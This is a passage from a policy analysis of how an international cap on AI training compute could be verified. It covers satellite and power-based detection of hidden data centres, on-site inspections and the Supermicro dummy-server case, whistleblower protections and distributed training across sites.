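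The missing chips would probably not all be in one place, and how they were spread out would affect which caps could be broken. If the 202,000 H100-equivalents were split into 202 sites of 1,000, each site would need 32 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP by itself, so the owner could break that cap in a reasonable time only by linking many sites for one training run. But each site could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, so a low cap would have as many as 202 possible violators instead of one. In groups of 16, the same chips would form more than 12,000 clusters. Each cluster would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and would be small enough to be exempt from the draft treaty's register.

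It also matters who holds the missing chips. There may be no forbidden training at all if 202 unrelated companies have each failed to fill in a form, but a single government holding all the chips could bring them together whenever it liked. Sales records alone often can't distinguish these cases, so the authority has to look for the chips. A site with 202,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 200 megawatts and be difficult to hide, whereas a site with 130 would use about as much electricity as a mid-sized commercial building.

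## Finding undeclared data centres from power use and satellite images

Unregistered chips still need electricity, and almost all of it turns into heat that the building has to get rid of. Outsiders can look for signs of both without the owner's help, and sometimes without the host country's. The lowest cap that such a search can support depends on its detection limit, the smallest facility it can reliably find.

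### The outward signs of an AI data centre

Operators pack AI chips close together so that the chips can exchange data quickly. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet that holds 72 chips, draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans and air conditioners can't remove that much heat, so liquid carries it to large machines outside. Some of these are air-cooled chillers, which have rows of fans that draw air over refrigerator coils, and others are cooling towers, which evaporate water.

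Analysts look for cooling equipment in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two other features they look for, a row of backup generators (usually diesel) beside the building and a substation that connects the site to the grid. American substations usually look like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, but Chinese ones are often indoors. A warehouse can be as large as a data centre, but it has loading bays and trucks around its edges instead of this equipment.

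Recognising these features takes detailed images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends pixels no larger than 50 centimetres, and under 30 centimetres to make out the fans on a chiller. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, imaging an area the size of the United States once would cost about $150 million. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, which have ten-metre pixels, show cleared land and new buildings but not cooling equipment.

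Construction is the easiest stage to see. The Federation of American Scientists' report follows a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Satellite images showed fenced construction yards in May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. Satellite images can therefore be a good check on a developer's claims about a known site. According to the same report, however, they are "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch", partly because recent images are harder to get than old ones.

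Commercial satellite images have exposed secret construction before. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes how researchers outside government found Chinese missile silos in images from Planet, a company that says its satellites photograph all the world's land every day.

Ordinary images show little about whether a finished data centre is running, but thermal images could help. HAQAST (2025), a NASA air-quality team, has explored measuring data centres' temperatures with the public Landsat 8 satellite. Landsat's thermal pixels are 100 metres across, so a 2,000-square-metre building fills only a fifth of one. The London company SatVu has released a much sharper image, with 3.5-metre resolution, of a large bitcoin mine in Texas. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, reports that it shows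 heat from the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. But by the time SatVu released the image, the camera that took it had failed and the company had no satellite in orbit, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. Bitcoin mines also produce the same kind of heat as AI data centres, so temperature alone can't distinguish them.

### Records, and who has to agree

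Utilities can see from their records which customers draw a lot of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and Epoch AI's analysts use these permits to learn how many generators a site has and how powerful they are. Not every local government publishes its permits, and the rules vary between countries.

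Anyone building a data centre also has to order transformers, generators and chillers, and the manufacturers know where they delivered them. An authority could require manufacturers to report large orders, much as it could require chipmakers to report sales. This idea has had little attention. None of the policy categories that Koopmanschap and Barten draw from eight proposals covers orders for electrical or cooling equipment. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, named after anti-money-laundering checks, comes nearest by proposing to combine many open records. It mentions a tool that some Ukrainians built to estimate their country's computing capacity from its public procurement website. Reports of equipment orders would probably produce many false leads, because hospitals, factories and ordinary data centres buy the same machines.

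| Sign | Way to observe it | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, outdoor cooling equipment, generators, outdoor substations | Satellite images | No consent |
| Heat | Thermal satellite images | No consent |
| The building's exterior in finer detail | Aircraft and drones | Access to the airspace |
| High, steady electricity use | Utility records | The utility's cooperation, and in practice usually the state's |
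| Orders for transformers, generators and chillers | Manufacturers' and customs records | Cooperation from the manufacturers or their governments |
| Vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions | Sensors near the site | Access to the surrounding area |

Manufacturers in other countries could report the orders they receive even if the host state refused to help. Ground sensors are useful mainly for confirming a suspicion, because someone has to know where to put them. Monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to add much, since a training run's heavy traffic stays on the cluster's internal network.

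Aerial inspection is easier when the government consents to it. In spring 2025, a chartered aircraft photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, though the permits offered to xAI covered only 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. A government running its own secret data centre could prevent such flights by closing the airspace.

### Why smaller sites are harder to recognise

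Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, so a site with 100,000 would need about 100 MW. This is the planned capacity of the Ajman data centre, which has 20 halls and a footprint of 100,000 square metres. A project this big needs a strong grid connection and a large workforce. Around 3,000 people were working at OpenAI's even larger Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025. Epoch AI argues that such projects are much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. Few other buildings use this much electricity, although some American cryptocurrency mines have capacities of up to 500 MW.

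A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents might cover only 2,000 square metres, but the array of cooling towers or large chiller plant it needs makes it recognisable. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array beside such a small building is unusual. Its electricity use is less distinctive, because paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses can also draw 10 MW around the clock.

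A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW. The cooling towers used at larger sites make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so this site would probably have air-cooled chillers. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices use the same kind of chillers, and even a sharper picture from a drone wouldn't show what they were cooling. Cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges have a similarly steady power load.

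A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents would not stand out in a satellite image or by its electricity bill. It fits in a 12-metre container and can use packaged air-conditioning units, which 43% of American commercial buildings already have. It draws about 100 kilowatts, and millions of American businesses use electricity in the same range.

Koopmanschap and Barten take their counts of data centres from Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023):

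| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | No estimate |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between the counts for 10 MW and 0.1 MW |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 10,000 to 30,000 |

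The range for 10 MW is a 70% confidence interval. It is probably too low because the data omit many companies' private data centres and many Chinese ones, and predate most of the recent construction boom. But the difference between the rows is large enough that these errors don't change the comparison. An authority searching for 10 MW sites has to sort through hundreds or perhaps a few thousand data centres, while one searching for 0.1 MW sites has to sort through tens of thousands, plus all the businesses with similar electricity use.

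### How well tested the 10 MW limit is

The figure of 10 MW comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

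This is weak evidence for a precise limit. Those four were the only sites below 10 MW, so the sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the program might have recognised a 5 MW site. The limit could also be higher than 10 MW, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the size of the smallest site the program recognised. They also don't give the number of large sites in the sample. If there were 30, the program could have recognised all of them and still miss almost one in ten large sites elsewhere.

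They don't report a false-alarm rate either, which matters a lot when searching a whole country. If the program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a country with five million commercial buildings would produce 5,000 false alarms.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis. They say it shows that detection is possible at that size, not that smaller sites are undetectable. The figure is plausible because the change in cooling equipment between 5 and 10 MW also suggests that recognition gets harder somewhere in that range. Some sites above the limit are still hard to recognise. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside, although Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

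Epoch AI's own survey is much larger than Clymer's test, but it answers a different question. It started in November 2025 with 13 of the largest American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It then covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and Koopmanschap and Barten use this figure. A year later Epoch AI had listed 96 sites, and it now estimates that the survey covers 46% of capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

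The rise from 15% to 46% in a year suggests that the early figure was low mostly because the analysts had looked in few places, so the remaining half may not be hard to find. But the survey doesn't show how well they could find data centres without leads, because they usually start from news, company announcements, databases or social media posts. For example, they learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times, then recognised the buildings in satellite images of the county. They do sometimes find sites by looking around. While searching for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they discovered others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

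The survey also provides little information about sites near the supposed limit. Its 96 data centres have a combined capacity of 15.1 GW for computing equipment, an average of 157 MW each. Epoch AI says that it may be missing many sites below 100 MW, which together could hold significant computing capacity. xAI's Atlanta site, one of the smaller ones in the data, has 11,470 H100-equivalents and draws 17.3 MW, according to Globaia's *Datacenter Buildout*, which republishes Epoch AI's figures.

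Satellite images are more useful for measuring a data centre than for finding it. Analysts identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and fans, and calculate how much heat the equipment can remove. From that they estimate the power of the computers, and the number of H100-equivalents if they assume a type of chip. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

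Heim and Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because the number and type of chips are hard to infer. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that nobody can see a chip from above, but thinks that broad estimates of capacity are still possible. These estimates can be good enough to catch a large false declaration. For example, if an owner registered 20,000 H100-equivalents at a site with cooling for 100,000, an inspector would have good reason to visit.

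Epoch AI has also studied Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China. Its *AI data centers* puts the site's capacity at 7% of that of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. That would be nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's current figure of 1.1 million for Colossus 2. This is encouraging for finding undeclared sites of that size, though Horinger is a known data centre.

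Intelligence agencies may do better than any of these researchers because they can combine satellite images with intercepted communications and informants, and can search for much longer. How much better is hard to judge from public information, so treaty negotiators would have to rely on their own agencies' assessments.

### From a detection limit to a cap

An authority can convert a detection limit into a cap by asking how much training the largest undetected site could do. For 10,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days, the interval between register updates in the MIRI draft treaty, the answer is:

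10,000 × 1.98×10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.5 × 7.8×10⁶ seconds ≈ 7.7×10²⁵ FLOP

Assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, remote detection alone could support a cap of about 10²⁶ FLOP, because a site able to exceed that cap within 90 days would be large enough to find. This also assumes that nobody deliberately hides such a site and that undetected sites do not train a model jointly.

| H100-equivalents at one site | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a year |
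|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.7×10²⁶ | 3.1×10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | 7.7×10²⁵ | 3.1×10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 7.7×10²⁴ | 3.1×10²⁵ |
| 130 | 10²⁴ | 4.1×10²⁴ |
| 100 | 7.7×10²³ | 3.1×10²⁴ |

Changing the assumptions changes the result, but not enough to make a low cap enforceable. With 16-bit arithmetic, the same 10,000 chips would reach about 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. With 8-bit arithmetic and a year of training, they would reach 3.1×10²⁶ FLOP, so the lowest enforceable cap would be about three times higher.

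Remote detection falls far short of what the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues would require. About 130 H100-equivalents can exceed that cap in 90 days, and they draw only about 130 kilowatts. The smallest sites that remote detection can find now have 10,000 H100-equivalents, 77 times as many. Remote detection is much better suited to the caps of 10²⁷ FLOP. Exceeding one of those in 90 days takes a site 13 times the detection limit, and exceeding it in a year takes a site about three times the limit.

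A given limit on a site's power will become less useful for enforcing a compute cap as chips improve. Satellite images of cooling equipment indicate a site's power use rather than its FLOP, and newer chips do more computation per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, a 10 MW site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and 23,000 in 2028, and its output in 90 days would rise from 6.5×10²⁵ to 1.8×10²⁶ FLOP. To keep the same assurance, an authority would have to raise the cap or find smaller sites.

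Monitors also have to find a site before the forbidden run ends. A new data centre gives some warning, since most take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, although xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. There is no such warning for a site that already exists when a treaty begins. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, that site would need almost four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves time to compare images and send someone to look. It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, probably before an analyst had examined any images of it.

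### When the owner is hiding the site

These figures assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the data centre, but a government that signs a cap and secretly breaks it would try hard to do so. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that concealment raises the detection limit, so that an authority can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think hiding 100,000 would be difficult, but say the uncertainty is large and the question needs more research.

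If the detection limit rose to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the supportable cap would rise tenfold, to roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. Even that cap would leave little margin, because a hidden site of that size would pass it in just under four months. Enough chips for such a site may already be outside official channels, since even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China is nearly three times that number.

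The AI Futures Project made a related estimate for Plan A, its scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. In *Introducing Plan A*, the group says it thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, using customer records and the visibility of large sites. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% confidence) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025.

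These numbers are judgements by people who say they disagreed with each other and remain substantially uncertain. They also cover everything a covert effort might obtain, which may be spread across several sites. But the numbers support Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion that a determined state could probably hide enough chips to break a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Combining satellite images with electricity records would make data centres harder to hide. An authority could notice a building that looks ordinary from above but uses far too much electricity, or one that has an ordinary electricity bill but far too much cooling equipment. This works best in countries whose utilities cooperate, so it helps least against a government that is hiding its own project. Even when a match is correct, the authority learns only that the building probably contains a lot of computers. It has to get someone inside,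 or hear from someone who works there, to learn whether they have AI chips and whether anyone is using them for forbidden training.

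## Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors inside a building can check things that satellite images and electricity bills don't show. They can open a cabinet to see whether it holds AI chips or ordinary servers, count the machines, and compare the serial numbers with the register. If the owner says a cluster is out of use, inspectors can unplug its power cables and seal them. But they can't tell by looking what the chips computed last month. For that, they need logs or monitoring equipment that stays on site.

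### Routine visits and permanent posts

In a routine inspection, inspectors compare a declared site with its owner's account of it. Avellar and Grunewald set out the steps for exported chips. Before the visit, the company sends its inventory, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will guide the inspectors. On site, the inspectors check a random sample of serial numbers and photograph the equipment, recording the time and place. Even a vague record can expose a large diversion, because inspectors will notice if a building is too small for the chips that should be there. Avellar and Grunewald rate these visits as highly effective, but would reserve them for high-risk exports because they take so much labour.

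Inspectors see only what is at a site on the day they visit. A developer with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, between two weekly inspections. This is a good reason to require continuous access to declared facilities, as Scher and colleagues propose. Under their treaty, the technical body could also demand copies of the unfinished model during a permitted run and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

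Keeping one inspector on site at all hours takes about five full-time staff. The United States and China would probably each want their own inspectors, so each site would need about ten. If all of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW needed continuous inspection, that would require roughly 3,400 to 13,000 inspectors. Moving small clusters into fewer buildings would reduce that number.

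Cameras are cheaper. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each one in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with a camera is recorded. But they warn that AI can now replace a live feed with a fake one.

Inspectors who visit only declared sites will not find an undeclared one. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on inspecting individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. To check for undeclared sites, an authority needs challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places it suspects.

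### Twenty visits a year

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets any member country request a challenge inspection on the basis of credible information. The treaty's governing body, the Executive Council, must approve the request by consensus. The host country then has 24 hours to admit a team that both it and the requesting country accept. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit.

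An owner could not empty a large data centre under observation within a day, but could erase the logs and send a large model's weights elsewhere within an hour. The draft limits the harm from this lost evidence by forbidding undeclared clusters above 16 H100-equivalents whatever they are used for, so inspectors only have to find the chips.

Small clusters are harder to catch through inspections. About 130 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and they fit in 17 standard servers, few enough to remove by truck. The 24 hours start only when the council calls for the inspection, so a host that heard about the request earlier could remove the servers before anyone was watching.

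The limit of 20 visits is a more serious problem. Suppose a country contains one hidden site, and inspectors have no reason to prefer any candidate over the others:

| Candidate sites | Chance of finding the hidden site in a year | Time to visit every candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 2 years |
| 400 | 5% | 20 years |
| 5,000 | 0.4% | 250 years |

A satellite search could easily produce hundreds of candidates, and false alarms could push the number into the thousands.

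Twenty visits could still be enough if the authority has good leads. If a tip is right half the time, one visit based on it has the same chance of success as 200 random visits among 400 candidates. The authority would also have to keep a few visits in reserve, because a government that has already had 20 visits knows that nobody can demand another that year.

### When a council member is the suspect

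At first the Executive Council would have two members, the United States and China. It would decide by consensus, so each member, including any that joined later, could veto any challenge inspection, even one on its own territory. The draft does not require a suspected member to abstain, so a government hiding a data centre could vote against the inspection.

The procedure would work better against other countries, which have no vote. But the two council members control most of the world's AI chips, so the procedure is weakest against the countries whose violations are most likely to matter.

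After a blocked inspection, the suspicious country could raise a formal concern, and the other would have five days to clarify the matter. In that time, 10,000 H100s could perform more than four training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the case would go back to the same council. Both countries' intelligence services would also keep investigating. A veto would itself look suspicious, although an innocent government might also refuse to open a military base.

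Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has a much better voting rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. With a council of two, the nearest equivalent would be to let each member order a fixed number of inspections in the other's territory without the other's consent. The annual limit already protects the host from endless visits, so the veto adds little that is legitimate.

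### The nuclear test-ban talks of 1963

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on how many on-site inspections a year to allow to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three, and the United States wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The governments needed inspections because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

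Neither three nor seven random inspections would have been reliable. If 70 tremors in a year had looked suspicious and one had been a test, three inspections would have had a 4% chance of finding it, and seven a 10% chance. Daley says that neither figure came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The 20 visits in the draft AI treaty seem to be a similar judgement, since Scher and colleagues don't derive that figure from a detection rate.

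The talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty the two countries signed later in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground tests, which required inspections. They agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but negotiators did not complete a treaty banning all tests until 1996.

A compute treaty could make the same compromise by exempting any cluster too small to find. Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 treaty as a precedent for starting with the largest data centres. That partial ban still kept most radioactive fallout out of the air, but a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would lose most of its value if it exempted clusters of 1,000 H100s, since each could exceed the cap in less than two weeks. The compromise makes more sense with a cap of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

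Inspections also give a rival a chance to spy, which was one reason the number of inspections mattered in 1963. Daley argues that AI makes this problem worse. Better analysis tools help inspectors detect violations in a developer's records, but also help them infer more of its secrets, so the developer has more reason to withhold the records. He considers an agreement to give advance warning of large training runs weaker than a cap, but thinks rivals might accept it while they continue to compete.

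The draft treaty would have inspectors review code and data under supervision and forbid them to take storage devices away, but they could still remember what they had read. Counting chips reveals much less than reviewing code, which is an advantage of limiting the size of undeclared clusters instead of what they compute.

### Dummy servers

The Supermicro case shows how someone might deceive inspectors who get inside. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the company with conspiring to divert its Nvidia-based servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers, then repackaged them in unmarked boxes and sent them on.

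Supermicro audited the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the real ones, in places where the buyer was supposedly storing its purchases. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, a surveillance camera filmed one defendant and a broker allegedly using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes.

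*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises an indictment alleging that the scheme got past the company's own checks. According to the indictment, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and ordered audits, but two of the defendants worked to get the holds lifted. One of the two is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for its servers.

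Much of this remains unproved. Ting-Wei Sun, whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) attributes the details about the dummy servers to the indictment, not to his plea. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager, has not appeared in court.

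In December prosecutors added a fourth person, Shuwei Shao. The Department of Justice alleges in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) that the group diverted technology partly on behalf of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and its customers. Supermicro is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

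A label with the right serial number doesn't prove that the right chip is behind it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works, look for signs that someone has moved the labels, and verify the identity of everyone present, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

Inspectors can detect large numbers of dummy servers by switching on a small random sample. If half the servers in a warehouse are dummies, testing five at random gives a 97% chance of finding at least one. If only 5% are dummies, inspectors need to test 59 for a 95% chance. A government could build better fakes, for example by putting old chips in new casings, so inspectors should also measure how fast each machine completes a known calculation. Inspectors can't test servers in boxes, so these shouldn't be registered as present until someone has unpacked them.

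The case also suggests two changes to the draft treaty. The draft lets officials search vehicles leaving a suspected site, but they should search arriving vehicles too, because anyone replacing missing chips with dummies has to bring the dummies in. And if the host can choose among inspectors, it may look for a friendly one, so it would be better to let the host reject a few names from a long list and have the requesting country choose from the rest.

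### Asking the people who know

Someone who works at a hidden site can tell inspectors where it is and what it is for. The draft by Scher and colleagues would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including employees, contractors, suppliers and officials, along with family members and close associates at risk. Governments could not dismiss, prosecute or threaten them, and confidentiality agreements would not apply to their reports. They could contact the technical body anonymously. Member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and help them travel safely.

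Asylum matters most for people reporting on their own government, which can't be trusted to protect them. Two American laws are precedents. A 1949 law let in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

Rewards could persuade more people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite the American securities regulator, the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Merrill Lynch settled for $415 million in 2016 over its misuse of customers' money, and in 2018 the three people who had reported it received $83 million.

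The same percentages of California's maximum AI fine of $1 million would give a whistleblower only $100,000 to $300,000, probably less than a year's pay for a researcher at a leading AI company. A government's secret project would pay no fine, so other member countries would have to fund the reward. Scher and colleagues leave whistleblower payments out of their text and note that some governments may see such payments as paying citizens to betray their country.

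Waiting for staff to come forward may not be enough, because their employer can stop them from contacting the authority. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews. If inspectors interview everyone, the employer can't easily tell who gave information. Researchers might know about a training run, while electricians and cooling engineers may know where a new cluster is without knowing its purpose. Inspectors could combine what the two groups tell them.

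There are few enough AI researchers to interview them all regularly. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so interviewing each of them once a year would mean about 20 interviews per working day. They also propose tracking where former AI researchers work and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. However, their draft allows the researcher's own government to oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. Few researchers would reveal their government's secret data centre with one of its officials in the room. A neutral body could instead record the interviews and keep the recordings sealed unless someone complained, which would protect researchers with less risk of intimidation.

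### Small and military projects

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of reporting a project in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probabilities in this table are only illustrations:

| People who know | If each has a 1% chance of reporting | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
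| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |

A project to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP within a year needs about 32,000 H100s, and builders, suppliers, technicians and researchers would all know something about it. Ten people could probably install and run 130 H100s, enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Even if each of them had a 1% chance per year of reporting the project, the chance of a report within those 90 days would be between 2% and 3%. Whistleblowers are therefore much more useful for enforcing a high cap than a low one.

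In a military project, each person is also less likely to report. Security services can vet staff, watch their communications and threaten them with long prison sentences. Many staff may believe the project protects their country. They may also not know they are breaking a treaty, because managers can divide up the work or tell them the run has approval. An offer of asylum does little to help someone whose family can't leave.

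Scher and colleagues hope that some insiders will come forward because they fear superintelligence. That motive is plausible, since some AI researchers already express this fear in public. But a government staffing a secret project would try not to hire those researchers.

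## Training runs spread over many sites

Hidden data centres are a bigger problem if several of them can train one model together. The estimate that remote detection could support a cap of about 10²⁶ FLOP assumed that they can't, so it was based only on the largest site the authority had missed. If they can, the authority has to account for the combined computing power of all the chips it has missed.

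Distributed training means training one model on chips at several separate sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reserves the term for runs that one organisation coordinates, and calls a run "decentralised" if a community provides the chips and no central body is in charge. The difference matters for enforcement, because a company that links its own data centres leaves very different traces from volunteers on the internet or a secret network of small sites.

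### Why developers train in one place

One H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so developers divide the work among many chips. In the simplest method, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of training text. Each group calculates how the weights should change, then the groups average their results and apply the same change to every copy before the next batch. They usually do this for every batch, and each time they have to exchange about as much data as the model contains.

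Data centres have special networks for the traffic between chips. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and separate servers exchange tens of gigabytes, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. A home internet connection typically uploads about 60 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the link between two servers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over such connections would take 5,000 years, because each of the run's roughly 235,000 updates would take eight days to exchange.

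The chips also have to keep pace, since one slow or broken chip holds up the rest. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Staff in a data centre can replace a broken chip and restart from a saved copy of the model, but this is harder if the chips belong to strangers on several continents.

### Exchanging less data

Low-communication methods let each site train for longer between exchanges. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. This cuts traffic between sites by up to 500-fold, and Epoch AI reports only a small loss of performance. Other methods make each exchange smaller by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes.

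Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as reducing the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a run in one data centre to produce an equally good model, though nobody has tested this at such a scale. In that case, 10²⁴ FLOP spread over 10,000 sites would produce a model no more capable than one trained with about 1.7×10²³ FLOP in one place, and a violator would need more chips and electricity to make up the difference.

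Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over many sites. Most of the sites can generate attempts at problems with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they need new weights only occasionally. The startup Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for its model INTELLECT-2, and spent four times as much computation on generating attempts as on training. As post-training takes a larger share of developers' compute, more of their work will be suited to running across many sites.

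### One company linking its own data centres

Large companies spread training over several sites mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 among the models trained in more than one data centre. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators are now outgrowing single data centres. Smaller customers can buy the same arrangement. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart into one cluster.

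Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a hypothetical network of 23 data centres beside American gas power plants, with 10 gigawatts of power and 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The network could perform 5×10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, fifty times the highest proposed cap. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer big campuses where they can get the power, because linked sites are more complicated to run and need permits from several jurisdictions.

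A network like this would be easy to find. Each site would use at least 300 megawatts, and satellite searches have worked for sites a thirtieth of that size. The chips would also appear in any serious registry. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Heim and Pilz add that linking many smaller sites would require large fibre-laying projects, which are hard to hide.

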